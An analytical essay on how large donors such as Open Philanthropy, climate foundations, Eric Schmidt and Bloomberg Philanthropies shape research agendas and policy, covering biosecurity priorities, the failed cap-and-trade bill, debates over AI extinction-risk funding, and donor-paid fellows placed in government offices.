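Carnegie's grants kept nuclear experts employed until a crisis came, but they also influenced what those experts worked on. In a field with many funders, a researcher turned down by one foundation can apply to another. But if one foundation supplies most of the money, its view of which risks matter can gradually become the field's view, even if it never tells anyone what to conclude.

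### Steering a field without giving orders

Suppose a virologist is interested in both hospital infections and engineered pandemics. If a proposal on engineered pandemics is three times as likely to win a grant, she will probably write that one. Five years later she has publications and students in the subject, and journals ask her to review papers on it. The field now has a specialist in engineered pandemics instead of one in hospital infections, even though she hasn't changed her opinions to please anyone.

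Grants also create jobs and fellowships, and the funder has a say in what the work will be. A two-year fellowship on engineered pandemics may be a young scientist's only way into policy. The fellows get to know each other, and some later run the institutes that hire the next group.

Dependence on a funder can discourage criticism too. Nisbet (2018), in *Strategic philanthropy in the post-Cap-and-Trade years*, points out that foundations are among the main patrons of academics and non-profit journalism, so the people best placed to examine them have reason to be careful. He cites the journalist Mark Dowie's allegation that the Energy Foundation, which distributes other foundations' climate money, warned grantees who questioned its goals that they might lose their funding. But when Delfin and Tang analysed climate and environmental grants in 2007, they found money going to local activists as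 well as to centrist national groups, and thought the usual accusations against foundations were too sweeping.

Grant data can't settle whether the main funder influences which risks are studied, because they don't record the articles that grantees decide not to write. A funder doesn't have to threaten anyone, because a think tank director whose grant is up for renewal in six months can see for herself that displeasing the funder might end it. Critics of big donors often have funders too. The Nathan Cummings Foundation, for example, paid $100,000 for an earlier report by Nisbet on climate advocacy and its funders.

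### Open Philanthropy and the worst biological risks

Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient Giving was then called, began working on biosecurity around 2015, five years after Sloan's programme ended. It has since made more than 140 grants worth about $260 million, according to a copy of its web page kept by Longterm Wiki. Open Philanthropy grew out of effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good. In a 2017 talk, Open Philanthropy employee Claire Zabel told members of the movement that they had known about biosecurity for a while but had not explored it as deeply as AI or global poverty.

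The programme concentrates on *global catastrophic biological risks*, a term with more than one definition. A widely used one, quoted in *For the Good of the Globe*, covers sudden and extraordinary disasters that governments and companies could not control even by working together. Yassif, Korol and Kane (2023), in *Guarding Against Catastrophic Biological Risks*, use the term for events that could severely damage civilisation and perhaps threaten its long-term survival. They call COVID-19, which caused about 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, a warning shot. Both definitions exclude most of what public health agencies handle in an ordinary year.

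Jaime Yassif ran Open Philanthropy's biosecurity programme before she joined the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit. NTI announced her arrival together with a $1.9 million grant from Open Philanthropy for work on catastrophic biological risks, its third grant from that funder since 2017. This is not improper, since a small field has few experienced people and they move between its institutions. But it shows how staff who leave a funder can bring its priorities to the organisations they join.

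Open Philanthropy's list of recent grants includes 24 for biosecurity, worth $32 million in total. Four organisations received about three-quarters of the money. The grants ranged from $7,500 for a networking event to $6.5 million for the Council on Strategic Risks, a Washington think tank, partly for fellowships. Others paid for a policy fellowship at the University of Maryland, a retreat on the treaty that bans biological weapons, and open access to a publisher's biosafety articles. A young researcher could plausibly win a fellowship, attend conferences and find a permanent job, all through organisations that Open Philanthropy funds.

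#### Lentzos's objection

Filippa Lentzos, a biosecurity researcher at King's College London, criticised the programme in a 2019 article for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, "Will splashy philanthropy cause the biosecurity field to focus on the wrong risks?" She wrote that biosecurity covers everything from natural disease and laboratory accidents to deliberate attacks, and that global catastrophes are among the least likely of these. Yet Open Philanthropy's money was "absorbing much of the field's experienced research capacity". She feared this could change the field's thinking irreversibly. Open Philanthropy had also become powerful in international biosecurity policy faster than academics could study its effects, and it answers to no electorate.

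Lentzos had explained in earlier *Bulletin* articles why she thought some of these scenarios so improbable. Building a dangerous virus from scratch is hard, and even experts struggle to make an existing pathogen more dangerous. Amateur biologists do fairly simple work. Terrorists have shown little interest in biological weapons of mass destruction and would face serious practical obstacles in using them. In 2017 she complained that Bill Gates's warnings about bioterrorists might draw attention away from governments, which are far more capable of building such weapons.

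The main reply is that an unlikely disaster can still deserve the most attention if it would be bad enough. In *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017) accept that the chance of human extinction from bioweapons may be low. Using rough estimates and conservative assumptions, they find that reducing this risk can still be more cost-effective than reducing the risk of smaller disasters, because extinction would also prevent all future generations from existing. Andrew Snyder-Beattie later worked on biosecurity grants at Open Philanthropy.

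Some invented numbers show what this argument depends on. Suppose ordinary outbreaks kill 10,000 people a year, and a $10 million programme would cut those deaths by 1%, saving 100 lives a year. The same money could instead cut by 1% the chance of a catastrophe that would kill a billion people. If the chance is one in 10,000 per year, the expected saving is

$$0.01 \times \frac{1}{10{,}000} \times 1{,}000{,}000{,}000 = 1{,}000$$

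lives a year, ten times as many. If the chance is really one in a million, the expected saving is only 10 lives, and the ordinary programme is ten times better. No one has the data to tell these probabilities apart, because no such catastrophe has ever happened. Counting future generations would favour the catastrophe work at either probability, but how much they should count is an ethical question on which biologists have no special authority.

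Lentzos and her opponents may also disagree less about the facts than they appear to. She was mostly describing what terrorists could do at the time, while Millett and Snyder-Beattie were concerned with weapons that might exist decades later, so both sides could be right.

Defenders of the programme also argued that established researchers who changed topic after hearing Open Philanthropy's arguments may have done so because the arguments were good. Other funders steer researchers too, and elected governments give little weight to foreigners, while people not yet born cannot vote. Open Philanthropy's money could also add to the field without taking money from existing work, and most private giving against outbreaks still went elsewhere.

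That last answer holds for money, but Lentzos was worried about researchers. A donor can double a field's budget in a year, but training an experienced biosecurity researcher takes much longer, so in the short run the new projects must draw on people who would have been doing other work. Over ten years, fellowships could train enough people to replace them. Lentzos's objection was therefore probably strongest when the programme was young.

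It's hard to say how much of the field's change Open Philanthropy caused. *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology*, a 2026 paper, reports that many people who work on reducing biological risk now give priority to harms on the scale of a pandemic. According to the paper, this is because nobody can prevent every conceivable misuse of biology, so overseers concentrate on the most consequential kinds. National policies and international guidance do the same. COVID-19 would also have pushed researchers in this direction. A study could count what established researchers published before and after their first Open Philanthropy grant and compare them with similar researchers who received none. That would be better evidence than either side has offered.

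### Design to Win and the failure of the climate bill

Large donors can have this kind of influence even in a field with many funders, such as climate philanthropy. In 2007, several of the largest climate funders agreed on a common plan. Six foundations, including Hewlett, Packard and the Energy Foundation, sponsored California Environmental Associates' *Design to Win* (2007), a report on how philanthropy could do most to slow global warming. The firm consulted more than 150 experts and favoured cost-effective measures that would stop countries from building long-lived sources of emissions, such as coal plants, and that applied where emissions could be cut most.

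The consultants' top policy priority was a *cap-and-trade* system, in which the government limits total carbon emissions, lowers the limit over time, and issues permits up to that limit, which companies can buy and sell. They also recommended policies for power, industry, buildings, transport and forests, because they expected over 30% of the necessary emissions cuts to cost more than the likely carbon price.

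The report *Design to Win* found about $200 million a year of climate philanthropy and asked for about $600 million more. (Nisbet describes this as tripling the total to over $600 million, but the $600 million was in addition to existing funding.) In 2008 the Hewlett Foundation made the largest grant in its history, a $500 million commitment to help create the ClimateWorks Foundation, according to the Hewlett Foundation's *ClimateWorks Pursues Sound Economics To Reduce Carbon Emissions*. ClimateWorks was to pass the money on to other groups. Its first head, Hal Harvey, had represented Hewlett on the committee that oversaw *Design to Win*.

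Nisbet calculates that the foundations behind the plan distributed more than $368 million between 2008 and 2011, and that 25 organisations received over half of it. Most of these were national groups of lawyers and policy analysts. Little money went to nuclear power, adaptation to a warmer climate or grassroots organising. The plan explains some of these gaps, since the consultants left adaptation out of their study and called nuclear power polarising. But they had also urged donors to speed up carbon capture at coal plants, which received little money too, so the plan evidently didn't determine everything the foundations funded.

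The consultants wrote that in the United States and Europe "it's not a question of 'if' there will be a carbon price", only of when and how. In June 2009 the House of Representatives passed a cap-and-trade bill by 219 votes to 212. In July 2010 Harry Reid, the Democratic leader in the Senate, gave up on finding the 60 votes needed to end debate, and the Senate never voted on the bill.

#### Skocpol and Nisbet on what went wrong

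In *Naming the Problem*, the political scientist Theda Skocpol (2013) blames the climate bill's failure on a strategy of private bargaining. Environmental groups negotiated the bill with large companies in the US Climate Action Partnership, where each member paid $100,000 a year. The companies could also belong to trade associations that lobbied against the result. The environmental groups had no such alternative, so they kept making concessions. The companies were supposed to bring Republican votes. Eight House Republicans voted for the bill, just enough to pass it, but no Republican senator would support it.

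Skocpol compared this with the campaign for President Barack Obama's health reform, which Congress passed in March 2010. Health reformers had built Health Care for America Now, a network of unions, community groups and consumer organisations with members in most states. When the Democrats lost a crucial Senate seat in January 2010, the network pressed nervous House Democrats to pass the reform. The climate campaign had no comparable network. Skocpol argued that its donors had invested in advertising and polling and treated the public as "a kind of background chorus". In May 2009, only 24% of Americans polled said they knew what cap-and-trade meant.

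Climate donors did try to reach the public, although it is unclear how much they spent. Skocpol puts the annual budget of Al Gore's Alliance for Climate Protection at $80 million to $100 million. Nisbet (2011), in *Climate Shift*, found that the Alliance spent $115 million over 2008 and 2009, including $34 million on advertising in 2009, although Gore had promised about $100 million a year. Another campaign, Clean Energy Works, sent around 200 organisers to 28 states, but it began only after the House had voted.

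Nisbet estimated that environmental groups spent $394 million on climate and energy in 2009, compared with $259 million by conservative groups and industry associations, although many environmentalists thought that their opponents had simply outspent them. Only 19% of the environmentalists' money, roughly $75 million, belonged to organisations that US tax law allowed to lobby without limit, compared with about two-thirds of their opponents' money, or roughly $173 million. The environmentalists therefore had less than half as much of the kind of money best suited to passing a law.

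Nisbet also thought the donors had defined the problem too narrowly. They treated climate change as a pollution problem that a carbon price, renewable energy and efficiency would solve. Critics whose work he reviews wanted more public spending on new technology and more support for nuclear power and carbon capture, which many conservatives liked. A donor who agreed with these critics would have funded engineers and moderate conservatives, rather than the unions and local groups that Skocpol's argument suggests. The foundations had spent too little on either approach for anyone to learn which worked better.

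#### The recession and the Senate's rules

Others thought that no strategy could have worked. Unemployment was high, and opponents told families that the bill would cost them up to $3,100 a year in petrol and electricity. Skocpol replied that health reform had passed during the same recession, and that the climate bill had moved faster in 2009. But the recession probably hurt the climate bill more, because a carbon price works by making energy more expensive, while health reform promised people insurance when many were losing their jobs.

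The Senate's 60-vote rule is a better explanation. In the House, 17% of the Democrats who voted (44 of 255) opposed the bill. If the same share of a 60-seat Democratic majority in the Senate had defected, 50 supporters would have remained, enough to pass the bill by simple majority with the vice president's tie-breaking vote. To reach 60, they would have needed ten Republicans, and probably more, because states that depend on coal and oil have more weight in the Senate than in the House.

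Skocpol accepted much of this. She called the failure unsurprising, given the Senate's rules and the regional divisions among Democrats, and in Grist's *Learning from the cap and trade debate* she wrote that future Democratic majorities would have to remove or weaken the 60-vote threshold. She disagreed with people who thought the bill had nearly passed. Eric Pooley of the Environmental Defense Fund had suggested that the campaign had carried out a reasonable plan poorly. Skocpol answered that the Republican Party had moved too far to the right for bargaining to succeed, particularly once Tea Party activists began defeating moderates in primaries. A sympathetic response, Grist's *What Theda Skocpol gets right about the cap and trade fight*, agreed about the Republicans but noted that many other people had failed to foresee the Tea Party.

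A network like the health reformers' might not have saved the climate bill in 2010. The health network helped hold Democrats together, which was enough for health reform, but the climate bill also needed votes from Republicans who feared losing their next primary. Better organising would have helped more over a decade than in that Congress. It is therefore hard to blame the donors' strategy for the defeat itself.

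The strategy left the movement without a backup plan. Senators proposed regulating electric utilities instead, or taxing carbon and returning the money to every citizen. According to Skocpol, both ideas came late and had no real coalition behind them. If a few foundations had spent the previous three years supporting either one, Reid would at least have had another bill with organised support.

The foundations did change course afterwards. Nisbet examined 2,502 climate and energy grants, worth $557 million, that 19 foundations made between 2011 and 2015. Less than $750,000 went to promoting a carbon tax or cap-and-trade, which had been the leading policy goal a few years earlier. More went to cities, poorer communities and public mobilisation, though large national organisations received most of the mobilisation money. The grants were still concentrated in a few organisations. Nisbet writes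 that 20 received more than half of the total, but the amounts he lists for them add up to 41%.

Other parts of the foundations' climate work went better. The consultants had also wanted donors to oppose coal plants, and Bridgespan's *Winning on Climate Change* credits the Beyond Coal campaign with helping to retire about two-thirds of those in the United States. Nisbet points out that cheap natural gas also helped a great deal. *Design to Win* was therefore only a partial failure, but many donors had backed its main political strategy, and they all lost when it failed.

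### Did AI safety donors push present harms aside?

Critics of AI safety philanthropy say it has drawn attention to a speculative catastrophe and away from harms that are already happening, such as biased decisions, misinformation and job losses. A 2023 *Nature* editorial called for an end to talk of tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. Soon afterwards, a *Washington Post* article linked the concern about catastrophe to donors, describing a billionaire-backed movement that recruited students at elite universities. *Big bang, low bar*, which discusses both pieces, notes that discussion of extinction risk had by then reached the White House, 10 Downing Street and the European Parliament.

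The charge holds only if donors made long-run risks more prominent, that prominence reduced attention to present harms, and the reduction affected what governments did. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) considers a related argument, that talk of extinction feeds hype and investment. It offers the simpler explanation that ChatGPT attracted the investment and the pace of development then made people more worried about extinction. But ChatGPT's release doesn't rule out donor influence. As with the Soviet collapse, a shock can create demand for experts while donors determine which experts are available.

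#### Hoes and Gilardi's experiments

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three survey experiments on whether reading about extinction makes people worry less about present harms. The experiments ran between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third. Hoes and Gilardi registered their hypotheses in advance and drew participants from an online panel, with samples balanced by gender and ideology.

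One group read five headlines and opening lines about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read about immediate harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing would not affect the answers. Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years and how large their impact would be.

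The headlines about extinction made people more worried about it, raising ratings of AI's capability to cause extinction by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. Concern about immediate harms did not consistently fall, and in the first study, ratings of AI's capability to cause them rose by 0.18 points. In every group, participants thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

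In the second study, however, people who read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After a correction for the number of hypotheses tested, this difference just missed statistical significance (adjusted *p* = 0.051, with the usual threshold of 0.05). The third study, which had a larger sample, found a small change in the opposite direction that could easily have been chance. The experiments are therefore good evidence against a large, immediate distraction effect on individuals. They don't show what happens after years of news coverage, because participants saw only five headlines.

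#### What officials attend to

These results are weak evidence about government, because a survey respondent can rate every risk highly, but officials can act on only some of them. If a legislative committee has time for six hearings on AI and spends three on extinction, it may hold none on discrimination in hiring software, even if every member is as worried about discrimination as before.

Donors who work on niche technology risks also rarely depend on changing public opinion. They pay for researchers, briefings and fellows in congressional offices, all of which can change what legislators hear. Similarly, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) treats Hoes and Gilardi's findings as evidence against distraction in individuals, but argues that they leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues,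 who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

There is little direct evidence about officials, and it is mixed. The UK held an international AI Safety Summit in November 2023. But *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that the House of Lords also warned that exaggerated fears about threats to human existence must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems. At least some legislators, then, had heard the argument about extinction and still gave priority to other problems.

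Researchers could better test whether donors displaced attention to present harms by counting hearings, staff and enforcement cases for each kind of AI risk, before and after donors' money arrived. They would also need a comparison group, such as countries where AI safety donors spent little. If attention to present harms grew as fast in countries with heavy donor spending as elsewhere, the claim would look weak. Until someone does this work, it is plausible but unproven. Coefficient's large share of AI safety funding makes it more likely that one foundation's priorities shaped the work on long-run risks, but it doesn't show that work on present harms shrank.

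### Whether donors should have this influence

Even a donor who chooses the right risks has more say over public policy than other citizens do. The political theorist Rob Reich argues in *Just Giving* (2018) that this makes large foundations hard to justify in a democracy. A foundation that makes bad grants can continue indefinitely, with a tax subsidy, while a company that sells bad products loses customers and a bad politician can lose an election.

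Reich nevertheless defends foundations that act as a source of discovery. Companies need profits fairly soon, and politicians need results before the next election. A foundation can pay for an experiment that may take 20 years and will probably fail. If it succeeds, government or the market can decide whether to adopt the result. *Design to Win*, written by consultants in 2007, had made the same case for climate philanthropy, arguing that donors have longer time horizons than politicians or chief executives and can tolerate more risk.

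This defence applies to a foundation only if it works on something that voters and markets neglect, if its projects are real experiments that people can learn from, and if a democratic body decides what to do with the results. The campaign for cap-and-trade meets these conditions only in part.

Climate was short of philanthropic money in 2007, when it received about $200 million a year while US foundations spent over $3 billion a year on health. But by 2008 both main presidential candidates supported some version of cap-and-trade, and in 2009 six of the world's 15 largest listed companies did too. The donors were helping a popular policy overcome its last obstacles, which is useful but isn't what Reich had in mind.

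The campaign also failed as an experiment. The sponsors wanted a single strategy to avoid wasting money on competing efforts. When the campaign failed, they had one result with several possible explanations, and people still disagree about whether the strategy, the recession or the Senate was responsible. The foundations would have learned more if they had supported three different approaches in different states.

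The campaign did meet the last condition. The foundations could not enact the bill themselves, however much they spent, and elected senators declined to pass it.

Emma Saunders-Hastings, another political theorist, argues in *Private Virtues, Public Vices* (2022) that philanthropy can undermine equality between citizens even when its results are good, because it lets the rich exercise power over matters that citizens should settle together. Reich judges foundations largely by what they contribute, so a foundation can answer him by producing something valuable, but that would not answer her objection. Even if Millett and Snyder-Beattie are right that preventing the worst pandemics is the best use of biosecurity money, one couple's fortune gave them far more influence over that choice than anyone else had.

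Her objection also applies to the Senate's decision. Senators were free to reject cap-and-trade, but donors had already spent years and hundreds of millions of dollars developing it, while the alternatives had little support. A final vote gives the public some control over what donors propose, but much less over which proposals are ready for a vote.

If foundations stopped funding research on niche technology risks, most of it would not happen, so voters would not gain an equal say over it. Saunders-Hastings's argument is therefore more persuasive as a reason to limit donors' control than as a reason to refuse their money. Lentzos would have less to object to if biosecurity researchers could choose some of the topics themselves, or if Open Philanthropy paid independent academics to study its effect on the field and publish whatever they found.

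## Paying people who advise government

Donors can also pay the salaries of people who work inside government. These advisers work in a government office under a government supervisor, while a non-profit pays them, often with money from one or two rich donors. The office gets a specialist it could not otherwise hire, but the arrangement raises the concern that the donor also benefits.

### How an outside salary reaches a government office

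Most of these schemes resemble one that the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) started in 1973, when it sent seven scientists to work in Congress. AAAS and many smaller scientific societies each choose and pay their own congressional fellows, who interview with several offices and usually work in one for a year. AAAS also places fellows in federal agencies, which normally pay for them. The programme has so many sponsors that no single donor dominates it, but Politico reported in December 2023 that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia were helping to fund AAAS fellows who worked on AI in the Senate.

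The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a Washington non-profit, runs a similar fellowship for AI and biotechnology. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) reprints Horizon's latest call for applicants. Horizon selects fellows through written questions, interviews, reference checks and a short paid work test. Fellows train part-time for about three months, learning how the federal government works and how to write a policy memo. They then approach offices and think tanks with introductions from Horizon, and most receive more than one offer.

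Horizon pays the fellow's salary, while the host directs and supervises all of the fellow's work. For 2027, a standard fellow will get $130,000 plus $20,000 in stipends for one year, which Horizon may renew once. When Horizon's funding ends, the host must pay the fellow from its own budget or lose them.

Congress has its own ethics rules for outsiders who work in its offices. A Senate office that uses an outsider full-time for more than 90 days in a year must get the person's written promise to follow the Senate's code of conduct, and must report who pays them. Under House guidance, offices should not give fellows work that would benefit their sponsors.

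Federal agencies often bring in outsiders under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 (IPA). Congress passed it mainly to help federal, state and local governments exchange staff, but since 1975 agencies have mostly used it to borrow people from universities, according to GAO's *The Intergovernmental Personnel Act Mobility Program* (1989). Agencies can also borrow people from some non-profits. Assignments typically last two years, and the borrowed person remains an employee of the home organisation, as FEDweek's *Intergovernmental Mobility Program Little Used, GAO Says* explains. The agency and the home organisation negotiate who pays. They must also sign an agreement covering the assignment's goals, salary, supervision and applicable conflict-of-interest laws.

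Those laws deal with donors only indirectly. The main criminal statute bars officials, including people on IPA assignments, from working on matters that would affect their own finances or their employer's, but it doesn't mention the employer's donors. An adviser on loan from a non-profit therefore can't help award that non-profit a contract, but may be free to work on a rule that its largest donor cares about.

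Nobody knows how many advisers work under such arrangements. GAO found in 2022 that the Office of Personnel Management, which oversees the IPA programme, lacked complete data on how often agencies used it. Agencies do not have to report their assignments to that office, as Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, complained in a letter (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024).

### Horizon's money and its fellows

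Open Philanthropy set up the fellowship as a trial and provided almost $3 million for the 2022 class. Horizon's co-founder Remco Zwetsloot ran it and told The Chronicle of Philanthropy (*Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?*, 2023) that he had done so independently. He said the plan was always for Horizon to become a separate organisation with several funders.

It is hard to tell how far that has happened. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which compiles tax filings, lists $30.1 million in grants to Horizon between 2022 and 2024. Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, Good Ventures, gave $11.8 million (39%). Another $17.7 million (59%) came through donor-advised funds, which are accounts at a charity from which a donor recommends grants. The filings name the charity but not the donor, so they don't show whether Horizon has a wide range of backers or depends almost entirely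 on one couple.

The yearly figures are less reliable than the total. Good Ventures recorded its whole gift in 2023, but Cause IQ shows that Horizon reported only $3.9 million in contributions for that year. Horizon may have booked a multi-year pledge as income in another year.

The programme has grown quickly. Horizon Institute for Public Service's *Senior Program Associate (Accelerator & Fellowship)* (2026), a job advertisement from January, reports more than 80 full-time placements since 2022 and another 35 fellows due to start in 2026, its largest group so far. Hosts have included the White House, the Departments of State, Commerce and Defense, and think tanks such as RAND and Brookings. Horizon's connections are not confined to one party. In Congress, it had placed nine fellows with Republicans and six with Democrats by the time of Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit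 placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. Cause IQ also lists Michael Kratsios, who became President Trump's director of the White House science office, as a Horizon board member.

#### Politico's investigation in October 2023

Politico brought the programme to wide attention when it reported that Open Philanthropy was funding more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. At the time, Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young were helping Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, lead an inquiry into how to regulate AI. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) recounts Politico's finding that all three had a fellow funded by Open Philanthropy working on AI or something close to it. So did Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had recently proposed licences for AI developers and whose fellow had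 come straight from OpenAI. Critics in Politico's report feared that the fellows would draw Congress towards long-term risks, Open Philanthropy's priority, and away from rules that would restrain companies sooner.

(Both Lazzaro and the Washington Examiner write that the IPA lets non-profits pay fellows in Congress. The statute covers executive agencies and support bodies such as the Library of Congress, but it doesn't name the offices of senators and representatives.)

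The striking number of fellows in leading offices doesn't show that anyone steered them there. A fellow who knows about AI and has several offers will naturally choose a senator who is writing AI legislation. Any programme that let specialists choose their hosts would probably have produced a similar pattern in 2023.

Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, made the most direct accusation. He said the AI industry was inserting staff into Congress who might write the laws on AI, and called this "a conflict of interest." His accusation fits Blumenthal's fellow better than it fits Horizon, whose largest known funder is a foundation rather than an AI company. But Moskovitz was also an early investor in the AI company Anthropic. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reports that he moved his stake,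 by then worth roughly $500 million, to his charity in 2025 to avoid the appearance of a conflict. He could still have profited personally from AI policy during the events Politico described.

Horizon replied that it takes no policy positions and does not screen fellows for their views, and that hosts decide what fellows work on. Zwetsloot said Horizon refuses money from donors who appear to want specific policy outcomes. These rules would stop a donor from ordering a fellow to support a bill, but not from choosing AI and biotechnology as the subjects on which Congress gets free help, or from ending the grants.

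Horizon could also end up with like-minded fellows even if its selectors ignore applicants' opinions, because effective altruists may be more likely than other engineers to hear about the fellowship and want it. There is some evidence that fellows' views vary, as the Washington Examiner found that some had published essays against apocalyptic arguments about AI and against heavy regulation. A confidential survey of all the fellows would be more informative than a few essays.

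### Eric Schmidt and the White House science office

Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, supported staff at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy less directly. As a limited liability company, his philanthropic company, Schmidt Futures, reportedly couldn't fund IPA posts itself. It instead gave money to the Day One Project, run by the Federation of American Scientists, a non-profit that could employ people and lend them to government. Schmidt Futures was one of the project's more than 20 backers.

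Politico reported the arrangement in March 2022. More than a dozen people in the 140-person office had been Schmidt's associates, according to a passage quoted in House Republicans' *Biden’s Science Office Indirectly Funded by Big Tech Foundation* (2022). But Business Insider's *Ex-Google CEO Eric Schmidt's charity paid salaries of 2 Biden science advisors* (2022) reported that Schmidt Futures had indirectly paid the salaries of only two of the office's employees. By December, Politico had counted more than two dozen officials across the Biden administration whose salaries Schmidt had helped to fund. The published accounts give no total for what Schmidt spent on these people.

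Officials didn't always treat the non-profit as independent of its donor. In January 2023 the Iowa Republican Charles Grassley wrote to the science office's director to ask for records. His letter (Grassley, 2023) cites an August 2021 White House email stating that the Department of Energy had "secured Schmidt Futures as a funding source" for Marc Aidinoff, a former adviser to Joe Biden. Aidinoff joined the office as a Federation fellow and became its acting chief of staff six weeks later, when the fellowship ended.

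The case for a conflict of interest is stronger with Schmidt than with Horizon. Schmidt held investments in several AI companies, including a defence contractor, while people he helped to pay worked in an office that shaped AI policy. *Ex-Google CEO helped shape Biden's Science and Technology Office* (Becker's Hospital Review) reports that the office's former general counsel had significant ethical concerns about plans for Schmidt's foundation to pay staff. *Playing Both Sides* (Winters, 2022) adds that the legal team urged one employee to withdraw from a Schmidt-funded fellowship. Winters, a lawyer at a privacy group, wanted Congress to pay for more expertise on AI so that government would not have to rely on outsiders with something to gain.

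None of this shows that a Schmidt-funded official changed a decision to suit Schmidt. The office's work on discrimination by algorithms would, if anything, have restrained AI companies. But an office that asks a donor to pay its staff will find it awkward to oppose him later, and outsiders cannot check whether it ever avoided doing so.

### Bloomberg's lawyers in state attorneys general's offices

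In August 2017 New York University's law school opened the State Energy and Environmental Impact Center with nearly $6 million from Bloomberg Philanthropies, the foundation of the businessman and former New York mayor Michael Bloomberg. The centre hired experienced lawyers and lent them to state attorneys general for about two years. The university paid the lawyers, while the attorneys general supervised them and gave them the title of special assistant attorney general.

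Unlike Horizon, the centre chose hosts by their policy positions. It asked attorneys general who wanted a lawyer to show that they were committed to "progressive clean energy, climate change, and environmental legal positions", which ruled out any who wanted to defend coal plants. A senator who opposes AI regulation, by contrast, can take a Horizon fellow and have the fellow draft arguments against it.

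Critics also objected because these lawyers could use the power of the state. Chris Horner of the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, obtained documents about the scheme through public records requests and published a report, *Law Enforcement for Rent*, in 2018. Two of the centre's fellows later worked on Minnesota's 2020 lawsuit accusing ExxonMobil, Koch Industries and the American Petroleum Institute of misleading the public about climate change. A company sued by a state expects the state's lawyers to have no stake in the outcome, so paying them privately is more troubling than paying staff who only give advice.

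In 2019 Virginia's legislature, then under Republican control, used the state budget to stop the attorney general, Mark Herring, from taking on lawyers paid by an outside body. Other states kept their outside-funded lawyers. The centre's supporters could reasonably answer that the attorneys general were elected, had chosen these cases themselves and could dismiss the lawyers. But Virginia's legislators were also elected, and they were supposed to decide how many lawyers the state employed.

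### Lobbying as a subsidy to allies

In "Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy" (2006), the political scientists Richard Hall and Alan Deardorff offered a theory that fits these arrangements well. They argued that legislators care about many more issues than they have the staff and knowledge to pursue. A lobbyist who supplies research, drafting and political intelligence helps a sympathetic legislator do more about one of those issues without changing her mind. This would explain why lobbyists spend so much time with legislators who already agree with them, which makes little sense if lobbying works by persuasion or by exchanging money for votes.

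A fellow is an unusually pure case of such a subsidy, because the legislator gets the labour itself. Suppose two Senate offices each have 100 staff hours a week for legislation. One wants to spend a tenth of its time on AI and the other wants to spend half. Each then receives a fellow who works 40 hours a week, only on AI. If an office wants to give AI a share $a$ of its total time, the hours it actually spends on AI are

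$$\max(40,\ 140a).$$

| Share of time the office wants to spend on AI | AI hours before | AI hours after | Other hours before | Other hours after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 10 | 40 | 90 | 100 |
| Half | 50 | 70 | 50 | 70 |

In the office that cares less about AI, work on AI quadruples because the fellow can't be moved to farm policy. The office that cares more moves 20 hours of its own staff time to other issues, so half of the donor's gift ends up paying for those. A donor who wants more attention to AI therefore gets more for the money from a mildly interested senator than from an enthusiastic one, as long as the senator is interested enough to accept a fellow and use the work.

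Hall and Deardorff's theory predicts that hosts will mostly be offices that already want to work on the subject, and that fellows will have more effect on how much those offices do than on how they vote. The New York centre made agreement a condition. Horizon leaves the choice to fellows and hosts, so they should usually share an interest in the subject, though not necessarily opinions about it. Offices of both parties take fellows, which is also consistent with the theory. In January 2026, TechCongress, another programme that sends technologists to Congress, had fellows with the North Dakota Republican Julie Fedorchak and the New York Democrat Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez.

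Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, may be an example. While his office had a Horizon fellow, it worked with the office of Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, on letters about the chipmaker Nvidia's dealings with China. Banks then introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American customers priority over foreign ones for advanced chips. The Senate included it in its version of the annual defence bill, but Congress left it out of the final law. Banks's office did not answer when the Washington Examiner asked whether the fellow helped shape the bill. Even if the fellow wrote the whole bill, Banks may already have wanted such a law, and the fellow may only have made it possible sooner.

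Hall and Deardorff's theory is weakest where an issue is new, because it assumes that legislators already know what they want and lack only the means to pursue it. In 2023, many members of Congress had no settled view about AI. An adviser who explains a subject to a senator for the first time can influence what the senator wants, as Carnegie's seminars may have done with Nunn. The theory is therefore only partly reassuring about fellows who work on niche technology risks.

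No published study appears to have measured whether donor-funded fellows change bills or votes. Most Horizon fellows get several offers, so some offices want a particular fellow and lose out. Researchers could compare what those offices did over the next two years with what the offices that got the fellows did. Offices that want an AI specialist probably plan to legislate on AI anyway, so comparing two groups that both wanted one would be better than only counting the bills that host offices introduce. Fellows might still choose the busier offices. Votes would be a poor measure, because in theory the effect would appear in drafting, questions at hearings and letters to agencies.

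### What remains when the grant ends

If the subsidy ends and nothing replaces it, the less interested office in the example goes back to ten hours a week on AI. The expertise stays in government only if the office hires the fellow or someone else to do the same job, or has learned enough to manage without one.

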